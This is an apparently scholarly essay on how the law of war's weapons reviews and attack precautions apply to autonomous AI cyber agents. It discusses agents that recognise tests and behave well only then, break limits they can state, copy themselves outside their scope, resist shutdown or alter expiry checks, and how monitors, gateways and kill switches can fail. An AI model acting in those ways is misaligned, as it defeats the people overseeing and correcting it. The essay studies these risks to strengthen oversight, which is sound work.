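The US Law of War Manual requires a legal review before the military acquires a cyber weapon, but it also says that not all cyber capabilities are weapons, as the Lieber Institute panel's report notes. An Army regulation extends the requirement to developing and fielding weapons. Agents in the Army's ECHOTRIBBLE programme that are meant to disable or delete targets would probably need a review, but those that only explore networks might not.

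The Pentagon's best-known policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, is more demanding. The current version dates from January 2023. Garamone (2023) reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that the department had kept the rule requiring commanders and operators to use weapons covered by the directive with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. Three senior officials must verify that certain systems meet seven criteria before formal development begins. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the directive also requires hardware and software testing, training in realistic conditions and an interface that is "readily understandable to trained operators".

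None of this applies to cyber agents, because the directive excludes cyberspace capabilities. According to the introduction to Liivoja and Väljataga's volume, the original drafters left them out because time was short and the subject was already complicated. A drone that selects its own targets may therefore need approval from three senior officials, while a cyber agent that does the same needs only the ordinary legal review, and only if it counts as a weapon.

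On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the defence secretary to update the directive by 3 September and to review it every year. The memorandum's aim, as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office, is to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later, Gallego (2026) asked the secretary in a letter how the department would reduce the risks of any revision that shortened testing or limited human judgement over the use of force.

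*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for a broader definition of autonomous weapons that would include the software that selects targets and decides when to strike. This could bring some cyber agents under the directive. A revision that only sped up testing would leave those agents outside the directive and weaken the best model the US has for a cyber equivalent.

### What evidence could satisfy a reviewer

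Reading the code won't reveal how an agent built on a language model will behave, so reviewers need evidence of what it does. Tattersall and Copeland propose a sequence of five steps, and an agent that fails one goes back for more work:

1. Engineers check the code, the training data and any built-in limits.
2. They run the agent against a copy of the target machine in a sealed environment.
3. They run it on a cyber range, a simulated network with other machines and users.
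4. They add a scale model of the physical equipment, such as the radars.
5. They test parts of it in a live network, probably without the component that does the damage.

The AISI and OpenAI incidents of July 2026 are a warning about the last step, and even about the second, because the test environment must be properly sealed. Goussac and Liivoja note that the companies that build military AI often hold much of the performance data, and that contracts and trade secrets can keep it from the state. A state's contract to buy an agent should therefore guarantee it access to the test records.

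### How many clean trials are enough

If the agent completes *n* independent trials without a deviation, a reviewer can say with 95 percent confidence that its true deviation rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It holds because an agent that deviates with probability *p* in each trial has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of completing *n* clean trials, which is about 5 percent when *p* equals 3/*n*.

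In the table, each trial is a full operation of 5,000 actions, or about three and a half days.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the deviation rate per operation | Time on a single test range |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 7 months |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 29 years |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | About 2,900 years |

The 0.1 percent figure is an upper bound, so an agent with 3,000 clean trials may fail much less often, but the reviewer has no evidence for a stronger claim. With 1,000 copies running at once, 3,000 trials would take about ten days, but 300,000 would still take nearly three years. A faster simulation would shorten the testing, if it stayed realistic.

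Counting operations is safer than counting actions, since deviations tend to come in clusters. The 60 operations contain 300,000 actions, which would support a bound of 0.001 percent per action if the actions were independent. Even then, the risk over an operation of 5,000 actions would add up to about 5 percent, the same bound that the 60 trials gave.

One deviation in 3,000 trials raises the upper bound on the deviation rate to about 0.16 percent. If the developers then fix the fault, they can't simply keep the 2,999 clean trials as evidence for the repaired agent, because they ran those trials on a different version.

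### When clean trials mislead

The rule of three assumes that the trials are a random sample of the conditions the agent will face. An enemy's network will differ from the test range because the attacker knows only part of the network and its owner keeps changing it. Vestner and Borgesano describe realistic simulation as particularly complex for both cyber tools and AI. If the range has no hospital that shares a storage system with the air-defence servers, even 300,000 error-free trials can't show what the agent does when it finds one.

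The enemy can also search for the agent's weaknesses. Suppose one file in 100,000 contains wording that makes the agent abandon its target list. Random tests would rarely trigger this fault, but a defender who discovers the wording can put it on every server. Expert teams that try to break the agent test for this danger better than more random trials would. If they fail to break it, that still doesn't put a statistical bound on the agent's failure rate, because the enemy may have more time or better ideas.

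A third problem is that the agent may recognise the test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety report published with the model in September 2025, recorded that in about 13 percent of transcripts from an automated audit, the model said it suspected it was being tested. The true rate of recognition was probably higher, since a model can recognise a test without saying so. Test recognition may also explain part of the improvement AISI saw when it replayed its hacking exercise with newer Claude models.

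Suppose, for illustration, that an agent recognises 90 percent of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only 300 of 3,000 clean trials are then informative, and the upper bound on its failure rate in operations it classifies as real rises from 0.1 to 1 percent. If it recognises 99 percent, only 30 trials count and the bound is about 10 percent. If it recognises all of them, the trials provide no evidence of how it behaves in such operations. A reviewer would not normally know which of these cases applied.

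An agent can also mistake reality for a simulation, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it took real people for simulated ones. An agent trained only on test ranges might treat a real hospital as part of the test. Reviewers should therefore test what an agent does both when it believes it is in a simulation and when it believes it isn't.

### What interpretability can add

Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal activity instead of its answers, could help reviewers tell whether an agent behaves well only because it recognises a test. In the 2025 system card, Anthropic reported that when its researchers suppressed internal signals they associated with recognising a test, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. A reviewer could ask for the same experiment on a military agent. If the agent then deviated much more often, the reviewer would have good reason to distrust the trials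 in which it had not deviated.

A small rise would be only mildly reassuring, because the researchers might have suppressed the wrong signals or only some of the right ones. Researchers can use current methods to find particular features in a model, but not to certify that it has no harmful tendencies. A reviewer also can't use these methods to answer the legal question, because an agent with an internal signal for "hospital" might still attack one.

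Lawyers disagree about how much it matters if nobody can explain an agent's test results. According to Tattersall and Copeland, the law doesn't require an agent to be explainable, so predictable effects are enough. Buchan is less comfortable with a system that distinguishes civilians from fighters in tests for unknown reasons, because its compliance "may be more luck than judgement". Tattersall and Copeland are probably right about the legal requirement. But Buchan has identified why the evidence is fragile, because a reviewer who can't explain the good results has little basis for expecting them in a network the agent hasn't seen.

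### When a change requires a new review

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, and an old weapon can become new if a state changes it enough. The Tallinn Manual experts thought that significant changes to a cyber tool require another review, but minor ones that don't alter its operational effects do not. Buchan uses a similar test of "material change". If a state modifies an agent built to defend its own network so that the agent can pursue intruders into their networks, the state has to review it again.

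Earlier cyber weapons give some guidance on when a modified agent needs a new legal review. Attackers constantly have to replace the exploits that get them into a network because defenders fix the flaws. Tattersall and Copeland think a state may not need a new review if the updated tool has the same effect on the same target network. They would want further analysis if the state changed how the tool spreads, what damage it does or what it targets.

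An engineer can usually tell which functions an update to fixed code affects, but an update to a language model can alter the agent's behaviour in ways its developer did not intend. It is therefore sensible to treat a new version of the model as a material change until tests show otherwise. New tools can be just as important. An agent that passed review when it could only read files becomes a different weapon once it can overwrite firmware, even if the model is unchanged.

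Learning in the field is harder to review because there may be no obvious moment of change. Australia's official guide extends the review across an autonomous weapon's whole life. Tattersall and Copeland likewise expect reviews of adaptive agents to become a continuing process. Buchan objects that Article 36 requires a new review only when something material has changed. The two positions may differ little in practice, since a state has to monitor a learning agent to notice a material change. A simpler solution is to freeze the agent's learning before launch and review any later version separately. But even a frozen agent can keep notes that influence what it does next, so its operator would need to limit or clear them.

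Cyber operations can also move too fast for a ministry's formal procedure. Vestner and Borgesano report that Germany reviews cyber tools while planning an operation and combines this review with the duty to take precautions. Most of the Tallinn experts thought advice from a military lawyer could replace a formal review. Such advice suits a small update to a well-tested tool, but it is a poor substitute for the first review of an AI agent because, as Buchan warns, commanders and their lawyers may lack the technical knowledge and have no experts to consult.

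### Can anyone review an opaque agent?

Buchan thinks reviews can work for AI if the reviewers attach conditions. They might approve an agent only for defence, only in stable and predictable environments, or only under direct human control. If the conditions can't be met or wouldn't be enough, they should refuse approval. On this view, the technical experts have to satisfy the reviewers that the system is explainable, predictable and secure, and any remaining doubt leads to tighter limits.

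The opposing view is that a sufficiently opaque agent can't pass a meaningful review. Goussac and Liivoja, who support reviews of military AI, hold that reviewers must fully understand a system and be able to foresee its effects. They acknowledge that machine learning may make it difficult or even impossible to assess reliability and foresee consequences. The ICRC goes further and proposes a ban on unpredictable weapons.

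Which view is right depends largely on what enforces the conditions. The reviewers couldn't establish that the agent itself would obey them, but engineers can separately test an outside barrier, such as a control program that the agent can't alter and that blocks every address outside an approved list. Such a barrier doesn't detect tests and change its behaviour in response. The reviewers can then approve an agent they don't understand, provided that everything it could damage within the barrier is a lawful target. They would have no comparable basis for approving the same agent for a commercial data centre, where the barrier has to let it operate among civilian machines.

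## Precautions in planning an attack

A legal review can approve an agent for certain kinds of operation, but the people planning an attack still have to decide whether the agent suits this network on this night. Article 57(2)(a) of Additional Protocol I gives them three duties:

1. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective.
2. They must take all feasible precautions in choosing the means and methods of attack, to avoid or at least minimise incidental harm to civilians.
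3. They must refrain from any attack expected to cause excessive civilian harm.

A human team can take many precautions during an attack, for instance by checking a server again before acting on it, but someone planning an agent's attack has to take most of them beforehand. The ICRC therefore considers the attack to begin when a person activates the weapon, much as several treaty rules on mines apply from when someone lays one.

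### What is feasible, and who decides

The treaties on mines and incendiary weapons define a feasible precaution as one that is practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, both military and humanitarian, so the law doesn't require every step that is merely possible. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold* (Margulies, 2020) lists factors commanders may consider, including cost, technical limits, and the wish to keep a tool secret or save it for a later battle.

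In cyber operations, secrecy could justify an exception to this rule in almost every case, because almost every tool loses value once the enemy has seen it. An officer who rejects the tool less likely to harm civilians in order to keep it secret should at least be able to name a later operation that needs it.

The duties bind "those who plan or decide upon an attack". When states negotiated the Protocol, Switzerland objected that this wording might burden junior officers with decisions that belonged to their superiors. Most delegations still wanted a single provision that covered everyone, including low-ranking officers in close combat.

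Jensen reads the phrase broadly, using an example from the scholar Merel Ekelhof. A fighter pilot attacking in bad weather can hardly see the target and relies on the aircraft's computer and a targeting cell that includes a lawyer. No single person in this chain does all the checking, so Jensen places responsibility on the whole chain, from the commanders to the people who developed and reviewed the weapon.

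That reading closes a gap in theory, but an engineer who trained a model two years before an attack hardly "planned" it. When many people are involved, each can also easily assume that someone else has checked whether a hospital shares the target's storage. A sensible operator would make one named officer responsible for that check.

### Verifying the target

For the air-defence attack, the planner would start with a map of the data centre's network. A human team, or an agent with read-only tools, would find the 50 servers, note what else runs on the same hardware and work out which civilian services depend on it. Analysts would compare the results with other intelligence, and a commander would approve the target list. With the map, the agent would need to search only one segment of the network, which removed nearly all the false hits in the earlier example.

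Margulies considers this reconnaissance compulsory wherever feasible, because an agent without it is "flying blind". It would be required even if someone had to carry malware into the other country on a USB stick. A state might also have to start in peacetime, since there may be no time to map a network once fighting has begun.

A spying agent sent to map the network can break shared equipment, and a defender who notices it may move the servers. Maps also go out of date. In a passage that Jensen quotes, the Tallinn Manual experts imagine a fully prepared cyber attack that is awaiting approval while an operator monitors the network. They would require that the commander be told of any material change as soon as possible. The planner of the data centre attack should check the map again just before launch and remove any server that has changed hands from the target list.

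A commander's approval adds little if the commander doesn't examine the proposed targets. Margulies warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. An officer who receives 49 matches at three in the morning may approve them all without checking. An operator could test for this by adding a few known civilian machines to a practice list.

Margulies also wants several systems to check each other's results, because a defender may alter its code to fool one kind of model. This works only if the systems really differ, since copies of one model tend to fail together.

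### Choosing the means and setting limits

The second duty covers both the choice of tool and the way the operator uses it. With an agent, much of the work is setting limits before launch. The ICRC points out that changes are more likely to invalidate the planner's assessment as an operation's area and duration grow. The table shows limits that might suit the air-defence attack.

| Limit | What the planner might fix | What could enforce it if the agent ignores its orders |
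|---|---|---|
| Targets | The verified servers, each identified by more than its address | A separate program that releases the disabling code only for a listed server |
| Area | The mapped segment | A gateway, outside the agent's control, that blocks other addresses |
| Duration | Six hours | Access keys that expire |
| Permitted actions | Reading files and stopping listed services | Accounts with no right to delete data or overwrite firmware |
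| Copying | None | Running the model only on the operator's own computers |

The last column matters most, because agents in the 2026 incidents broke limits that they could state correctly. But none of these barriers is complete. Once the agent controls a machine inside the data centre, it can use that machine to reach others directly, so the gateway would have to inspect the agent's commands as well as the addresses it contacts. An agent with limited accounts may gain more rights. Keeping the model on the operator's computers prevents it from copying itself into the enemy's network, but the agent could still leave behind a small program that runs without the model. This arrangement also rules out attacks on networks with no outside connection.

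The ICRC does not accept that a technical feature such as self-deactivation fulfils the duty to take precautions by itself. But it thinks such features matter when a commander can choose between several autonomous weapons, and the duty may then require the one that people can quickly interrupt.

Planners also have to consider whether to use an agent at all. In the ICRC's view, using an autonomous weapon can't excuse skipping a precaution that would have been feasible with another weapon. If a human team could disable the servers with less harm to civilians, planners may have to send the team instead. But they don't always have to prefer people, since a team that needs three weeks to break in isn't a feasible alternative if the air raid is tonight.

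The more serious alternative to an agent is often a simpler program. If the planner has a verified list and a good map, fixed code that disables those 50 servers and nothing else may work just as well, with much less risk of deviation. An agent is most useful when the network is unfamiliar or keeps changing, which is also when the planner can verify the least. One solution is to have the agent find a way in and use fixed code to disable the servers.

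The same duty could sometimes require a state to use an agent. Margulies argues that states must use more precise technology when they feasibly can, and that more of it becomes feasible as prices fall. Jensen would hold autonomous weapons to the "best application possible" of the law, even where no human could match it. A state that already had an agent with a better record than its human teams would need a reason not to use it, though neither argument requires states to build agents they can't afford.

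A lower average error rate might not be enough to decide between agents and human teams. Suppose that over 100 similar attacks, human teams would wrongly disable 200 ordinary civilian servers, while agents would wrongly disable 50 and also destroy one hospital's records. Many commanders would reasonably choose the human teams, even though the agents make far fewer mistakes. Article 57 does not specify how to weigh a hospital's records against 150 ordinary servers.

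If disabling a controller on a military base or servers in a commercial data centre would bring a similar advantage, Article 57(3) requires the planner to choose the controller, provided that attacking it endangers civilians less. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, note that the United States does not regard this provision as customary law.

### What counts as expected harm

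The third duty applies the proportionality rule. Suppose the attack on the data centre will interrupt a billing service for two hours, and the agent has a 1 percent chance of also disabling a hospital's records.

The billing outage may not count. According to *Proportionality*, a guide from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, the Tallinn experts agreed that harm has to go beyond inconvenience or irritation to count. Austria and Costa Rica also count the loss of a civilian system's function, and Austria would count even a temporary loss.

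Losing the hospital's records would clearly be serious, especially if it delayed treatment. Most military manuals let planners count such indirect harm, though the 2016 edition of the US manual leaves out "remote" harm. The harder question is whether a 1 percent chance of the loss makes it "expected". Schmitt and Schauss describe three answers:

- The experts who wrote a manual on air and missile warfare at Harvard count harm that is more likely than not.
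- Most of the Tallinn experts count harm in full once the attacker reasonably expects it, and ignore it if it is merely speculative.
- A minority of the Tallinn experts would adjust for probability, so that less likely harm needs less military advantage to justify it. Schmitt and Schauss agree with them.

Schmitt and Schauss express their own approach as a formula, in which an attack is unlawful if

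Σ (value of each civilian harm × its probability)

is excessive relative to

value of the military effect × its probability.

They stress that this is a way of thinking and that nobody can really measure these values, but invented numbers still help show the stakes. Suppose the billing outage counts as 1 unit of harm and the loss of the hospital's records as 500. Suppose also that a commander would consider more than 3 units excessive in an attack on a minor military database, and more than 50 in an attack on the air-defence network.

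| Reading of "expected" | Harm counted | Minor database | Air-defence network |
|---|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | 1 | Lawful | Lawful |
| In full if reasonably expected, and 1% is speculative | 1 | Lawful | Lawful |
| In full if reasonably expected, and 1% is enough | 501 | Excessive | Excessive |
| Weighted by probability | 1 + (0.01 × 500) = 6 | Excessive | Lawful |

The majority's approach gives opposite answers depending on whether the planner classifies the 1 percent risk as expected or speculative. People don't ordinarily say they "expect" something with a 1 percent chance of happening, but a risk that has shown up repeatedly in tests is hardly speculative either.

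The drafting history slightly favours a threshold. The negotiators chose "expected to cause" over "create a risk of", which sounds more demanding, although the official who reported on the talks could not explain the difference. But under the British manual, an attack is disproportionate if it creates a "foreseeable risk" of excessive harm. Prosecutors in the Gotovina case also argued that both harm and advantage should be weighed by their likelihood.

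Weighting protects civilians better than the Tallinn majority's approach when harm is unlikely, but less well when harm is likely. If the chance of losing the records were 60 percent, a planner who used weighting would count 301 units, while the majority would count all 501.

Unlikely harm is the bigger problem for cyber agents because a state may launch them many times. If 100 attacks each carry an independent 1 percent risk that a hospital loses its records, the chance of at least one such loss is 63 percent. A planner who treats 1 percent as negligible would leave the hospital out of all 100 assessments. Under the weighted reading, the planner counts 5 units for the hospital each time, or 500 in total, which matches the one hospital the attacks would disable on average. The weighted reading therefore seems better for agents, even though most of the Tallinn experts rejected it.

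Weighting harm by its probability requires a credible estimate of that probability. By the rule of three, showing that the risk is at most 1 percent takes about 300 trials without a failure, in networks where a hospital was similarly exposed. If the agent recognised all but 30 of those trials as tests, only those 30 would count, and the risk could be as high as 10 percent. The weighted harm would then be 51 units, just over the commander's limit even for the air-defence network.

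The military advantage is also uncertain, because the agent may fail to disable the servers. The ICRC accepts that planners may judge the advantage of each strike in light of the attack as a whole, such as when a set of loitering weapons destroys radars as part of an attack on an air-defence system. But the whole attack has to be a finite event with defined limits, so this justification is harder to use for an agent with no end date or fixed area.

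### Whether deviation belongs in proportionality at all

Some harm from deviation may fall outside the proportionality rule. EJIL: Talk!'s *Joint Symposium*, on a Chatham House study of proportionality, explains that the rule covers only incidental harm, which occurs during an attack on a military objective. If the agent shuts down an air-defence server and crashes the hospital's storage on the same hardware, the harm is clearly incidental. The harm is much less clearly incidental if the agent breaks into the hospital to steal passwords and wipes the records to cover its tracks.

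Wood would still treat the second case as part of a single attack on the air-defence network. The ICRC treats each strike as an attack, so wiping the records would be an attack on a civilian object, which no military advantage can justify. Schmitt and Schauss deal with the related problem of mistaken targets separately, at the verification stage, by multiplying the value of the unintended harm by the chance of misidentifying the target and the chance that the strike does damage. Their approach would still let a valuable target justify some risk of hitting the wrong one.

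Whichever view is right, the planner can't ignore the 1 percent. The rule requiring planners to choose means of attack that minimise incidental harm does not contain the word "expected". If the planner could feasibly remove the agent's access to the hospital's storage, not doing so would be hard to defend, even if the attack would be proportionate anyway.

### Three standards and a disobedient agent

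Jensen judges autonomous systems by whether they comply with the law rather than by whether a human controls them. Jensen goes through Article 57 duty by duty and finds none that only a human could perform. But Jensen also holds that a state may not field a system that can't apply the required precautions, and relies on legal review to keep such systems out of use.

This relies heavily on the review, despite the limits of clean trials. A planner also can't observe before launch whether an agent will comply, but an engineer can check in advance which systems it has access to. Human control may have no value in itself, as Jensen argues, but it is often what the planner has evidence about. Jensen also set aside systems capable of "cognition", so it is unclear how far the argument extends to an agent that reasons about whether its orders still apply.

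Margulies proposes four precautions: reconnaissance, coordination between different systems, repair of unintended damage, and review after the operation. States that took them would earn a margin of appreciation, meaning some deference if their response went a little beyond strict proportionality. This proposal covers self-defence and countermeasures (otherwise unlawful acts that a state takes to make another state stop breaking the law). For attacks in an armed conflict, Margulies claims instead that these steps satisfy the duty of precaution. Margulies admits that parts of the scheme go beyond current law.

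An operator could take all four steps and still launch an agent that ignores its limits, because none of the steps restricts what the agent is able to do. A planner can learn from reconnaissance where the hospital's records are, but that doesn't keep the agent away from them. Repair would help with the billing service, and Margulies would let a prompt fix reduce the harm that counts against the attack. But a patch can't restore deleted records that have no backup. The proposal's treatment of doubt is more useful. If a state can't be reasonably certain that its agent is precise enough to avoid excessive harm, Margulies would treat the use of the agent as grounds for inferring that the state broke the proportionality rule. A state would often lack that certainty about an agent with a record of leaving its scope.

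The ICRC requires users to assess every possible strike in advance. An agent that may ignore its orders could strike anything it can reach, and no planner could assess every machine connected to the internet. Limiting the assessment to reasonably foreseeable changes, as the ICRC does, helps little, because the ICRC also expects users to consider errors, malfunctions and tampering, and it is now foreseeable that an agent may deviate from its orders.

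A planner who rejects the ICRC's demand that every possible strike be lawful can still use its method. The planner can list what the agent could damage if it ignored all its instructions and were limited only by outside barriers, then weigh each item by its probability. If the agent has the rights to erase the storage that holds the hospital's records, those records belong on the list, even if the orders clearly forbid touching them.

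## Precautions while the agent runs and after control is lost

The facts behind a plan can change soon after launch, for example if a clinic rents one of the listed servers or the agent starts probing a supplier. The rules that matter most during this period are Article 57(1), which requires constant care to spare civilians throughout military operations, and Article 57(2)(b), which requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the attack is unlawful.

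### Constant care

Many lawyers read the duty of constant care as a mere statement of purpose because it is so general. In *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, Quéguiner (2006) takes the broad view that the duty has legal force of its own and covers operations short of an attack.

The duty of constant care can apply even to operations that never damage a computer. Harrison Dinnis, a legal scholar, gives the example of an agent that corrupts the data an enemy uses to train its AI. If the enemy's system then starts striking civilians, the agent's operator has failed to take constant care, even if corrupting data isn't an attack.

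The Tallinn Manual experts thought the word "constant" makes the duty of care a continuing one for everyone involved. In a passage that Jensen quotes, they say it requires "situational awareness at all times" in cyber operations. It is more workable to read the duty as requiring more care as the risk to civilians grows, because the literal reading would rule out sending an agent anywhere its operator can't observe it. An agent reading files on an isolated military network may need only occasional checks, while one working next to a hospital's storage may need someone watching throughout.

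Jensen adds that the system itself must be able to exercise constant care. He cites Chris Jenks and Rain Liivoja, who think an uncrewed aircraft should not crash into civilian objects when its communication link fails. Likewise, a cyber agent that loses contact should stop in a way that leaves the machines around it working.

### Cancelling or suspending an attack

The duty in Article 57(2)(b) applies if the target turns out to be non-military or specially protected, or if the expected civilian harm turns out to be excessive. Quéguiner admits that the rule looks redundant, since other articles already forbid such attacks. It is useful because it also binds the people who carry out an attack, who are often not the people who planned it.

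In April 1999, after NATO aircraft had repeatedly struck a convoy in Yugoslavia, planners began to doubt that it was military, because Yugoslav forces did not usually travel in such large convoys. They suspended the attack for more than 20 minutes and sent a slower aircraft to look. When they learned that some of the vehicles were civilian, they cancelled the attack. In the same war, a pilot who had just fired a laser-guided weapon at a radar noticed a church nearby and steered the weapon into the woods.

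In both cases, somebody received new information and could still act on it. A cyber agent may find the clinic's files, but the law binds only its operator, who may know nothing about them. Article 57(2)(b) doesn't specify to whom the problem must "become apparent". If only human awareness counts, operators could avoid the duty by not checking what the agent has found.

The duty of constant care partly closes this gap. The humanitarian organisation Diakonia also explains that parties can't rely only on earlier estimates of civilian harm and must take account of changes on the ground. The law should arguably go further and treat an operator who relied on the agent to check a target as knowing whatever the agent records about it, but this is not a settled rule.

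The agent could carry out part of the duty itself by inspecting each server again just before disabling it. But proportionality is hard to judge from one server. Quéguiner discusses an order to destroy every bridge over a river. Each pilot might think that destroying one bridge isn't worth the harm, even though the operation as a whole is lawful. Still, a tank driver who sees fleeing civilians sheltering under a bridge must at least suspend fire and ask for confirmation. An operator with 100 agents could similarly have each one pause and report anything the plan didn't mention, and leave the overall judgement of proportionality to a person.

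### When the agent is faster than its operator

The Lieber Institute panel thought commanders must watch for signs that an AI system is behaving in unintended ways, and decide in real time whether its use is still lawful. At one server a second, an agent would disable 49 servers before most officers had read the first alert, so a supervisor with a stop button would have little control over such an attack.

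However, much of this speed is the operator's choice. The agent could disable five servers at a time and wait three minutes between batches for an officer to check the results. The nine pauses would add 27 minutes to an attack on 49 servers, but the enemy would notice the first failures and start defending the rest. If the air raid needs all the servers to fail together, the agent could instead gain access to every server, report what it found and wait for a final order. An officer could then cancel the attack before it did any damage, although a defender might discover the agent while it waited.

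### Stealth against supervision

An operator needs contact with an agent to follow what it does and stop it. But the defender or an internet company may be monitoring the networks that carry their messages, and each message can reveal where the agent is and who launched it. The AI policy researchers who made the loss-of-control argument in March 2026 therefore expect states to launch agents without regular contact, which would make most ordinary supervision impossible. Yet they also suggest that humans should supervise agents sent to destroy physical systems at all times and be able to override them immediately. To follow that advice, a state would have to give up such operations whenever it couldn't maintain contact.

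Whether the law requires the same sacrifice depends partly on the word "feasible". It appears in the duties to verify targets and to choose careful means of attack, so military considerations, including secrecy, can limit those duties. The duty to cancel an attack, in Article 57(2)(b), does not include the word. The drafters also gave that duty no exception like the one in the next subparagraph, which requires advance warning of attacks "unless circumstances do not permit"; Quéguiner explains that surprise can be essential to an attack's success.

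Under the Protocol, an operator who learns that the agent is wiping a hospital's records, and who can stop it, must do so even if the stop signal exposes the whole operation. The customary rule, as stated in Rule 19 of the ICRC's study, is slightly weaker because it requires a party to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend the attack. An American operator could try to rely on that wording, but keeping the operation secret would be a poor reason to let such serious harm continue.

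Secrecy has more influence on how closely the operator must watch the agent. An operator may be able to justify having no link to the agent by showing that continuous contact would have given it away. But the planner must then assess the attack as one that nobody can correct after launch. If the expected harm is excessive on that assumption, Article 57(2)(a)(iii), which also has no exception for feasibility, forbids the launch even if a link would have made the attack lawful.

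Deniability deserves less weight than secrecy in judging which precautions are feasible. The accepted definition of "feasible" refers to humanitarian and military considerations, while a government's wish to avoid blame is mainly political.

Nobody can recall an artillery shell either, but it lands before much can have changed, whereas an agent may keep working for weeks.

Contact can also be periodic. The operator could require the agent to report and collect a new permission every six hours, and to stop if none arrived. If the agent went wrong at a random moment, the operator's next chance to intervene would come three hours later on average and six hours later at most. At one action a minute, the agent could take up to 360 actions before then. Hourly contact would reduce the maximum to 60, but it would give the defender six times as many messages to detect.

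### Safeguards for an agent out of contact

Several technical safeguards could partly replace a human supervisor. The table includes the renewable permission because it continues to work after contact fails.

| Safeguard | What it guards against | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | An agent or copy that outlives the operation | It does nothing before the date, and the agent may alter the clock or the check |
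| Renewable permission | Loss of contact | Its messages may reveal the agent, and the enemy can stop the agent by blocking them |
| Automatic shutdown on doubt | Unfamiliar machines, conflicting evidence, tampering | A confident but mistaken agent carries on, and the enemy can create doubt deliberately |
| A second system watching the first | Tampering and departures from the task | It may share the agent's flaws, or the enemy may take over both |
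| Remote shutdown | Anything the operator notices in time | The signal may not arrive, or the enemy may learn to send it |

An expiry date limits how long an error can last, but it can't respond to new information. It therefore helps with constant care but doesn't fulfil the duty in Article 57(2)(b) to cancel or suspend an attack when it becomes apparent that the attack would be unlawful.

Automatic shutdown can respond, but the longer an operation runs, the more likely a false alarm becomes. If the shutdown wrongly stopped a well-behaved agent on one action in 1,000, it would have a 99.3 percent chance of stopping that agent before the end of a 5,000-action operation. For 90 percent of well-behaved agents to finish, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 47,000 actions. Commanders would be tempted to make the shutdown less sensitive, while the March 2026 researchers want it to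 err on the side of stopping. Stopping can also cause damage, for instance if the agent has overwritten only half of a controller's firmware.

The researchers suggest that a second system, built on a different model, could watch the agent. It could read the agent's outputs and shut the agent down, but the two would share no memory. The researchers describe this as a weaker version of arrangements that AI safety researchers have designed, because no human is available to make the final check.

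The second system helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. If an agent has a 1 percent chance of wiping a hospital's records, a monitor that catches 90 percent of such failures would reduce the risk to 0.1 percent. But if half of the failures come from a flaw that both systems share, and the monitor misses all of those while catching 90 percent of the rest, the risk would fall only to 0.55 percent.

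To shut the agent down remotely, the operator needs a signal that always works and that the enemy can never use. Instructing the agent to stop on command is unlikely to be enough, because developers will have built it to resist shutdown. The researchers propose a hidden trigger, similar to the one in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool in which someone planted malicious code that only the holder of a particular cryptographic key could activate. The operator would still have to deliver the trigger without revealing who sent it, and prevent the agent from learning about it in training and disabling it.

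The researchers say that many of their proposed safeguards rely on "immature or untested" technology, so a commander shouldn't assume that any of them will work in an enemy's network. An alarm also helps only if someone acts on it, which OpenAI's staff failed to do before the Hugging Face break-in.

### When an unsupervised attack could be lawful

A legal analysis that treats these rules as duties of due diligence (making every effort to manage a risk) accepts that a cyber attack can be lawful without real-time human control, but only in a very narrow set of cases. It requires all of the following:

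- The target is a predetermined military one that technical data can easily identify, and people have validated it before the attack.
- The target has no connection to civilian infrastructure.
- The environment is static and predictable, and the attacker can exclude any effect on civilians with certainty.
- The agent is not unpredictable, unreliable or unexplainable.
- Any expected civilian harm is proportionate to the military advantage.
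- The agent will suspend or abort the attack in case of doubt.

Otherwise, the analysis would generally require some human control during the attack, and more for agents that use AI, for complex and changing networks, and for defensive agents that react to attacks nobody planned for. Under this analysis, human control counts as a precaution only when it would reduce the risk of harm, so having an officer approve alerts without reading them wouldn't qualify.

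The US position is different. Jensen quotes Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, who said in 2019 that human control can help apply the law's principles but should not be "an end in itself". Article 57 also doesn't require certainty about effects on civilians.

Requiring explainability seems too strict for an isolated network if a reliable barrier confines the agent's mistakes to military servers. The conditions about the network are much easier to defend, because without them an unsupervised agent could discover a civilian system its operator hadn't considered, and nobody would be able to intervene.

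### After control is lost

Suppose the agent has copied itself to a hosting company's servers outside the data centre and no longer responds. The state may be responsible for the harm already done, but its officers also have duties concerning any further harm, some with a much firmer legal basis than others.

| Step | Legal basis | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Stop an unlawful attack where possible | Article 57(2)(b) and custom | Firm |
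| Warn civilians about attacks the agent may still carry out | Article 57(2)(c) | Firm for planned attacks, arguable here |
| Give defenders technical details or a repair | Constant care, at most | Mostly a proposal |
| Investigate suspected war crimes | Treaty law and custom | Firm |
| Review serious failures that nobody suspects were crimes | Constant care, on a broad reading | Mostly a proposal |

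The operator might stop the agent by cancelling its access keys, shutting down any operator-owned computers it still uses and sending the shutdown signal. Copies on other people's machines are harder to remove, because the operator might have to break into those machines again. The US Justice Department once obtained a warrant to remove malware from hundreds of computers in the United States, but an American warrant gives no authority over computers abroad, so the operator would probably need help from their owners or from other governments. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) suggest in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that war might also make an escaped agent harder to detect, trace and stop, though they call this part of their argument speculative.

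The duty to warn dates back at least to the Lieber Code, the American army's rules of 1863, which directed commanders to give notice before a bombardment so that civilians could leave. The usual reason for not warning is to preserve surprise, but a state has little surprise left to protect once its agent is attacking targets the state never chose. It is less clear whether the duty in Article 57(2)(c) covers attacks that nobody ordered, but the better view is that it should, at least when the operator knows which systems the agent is likely to attack next.

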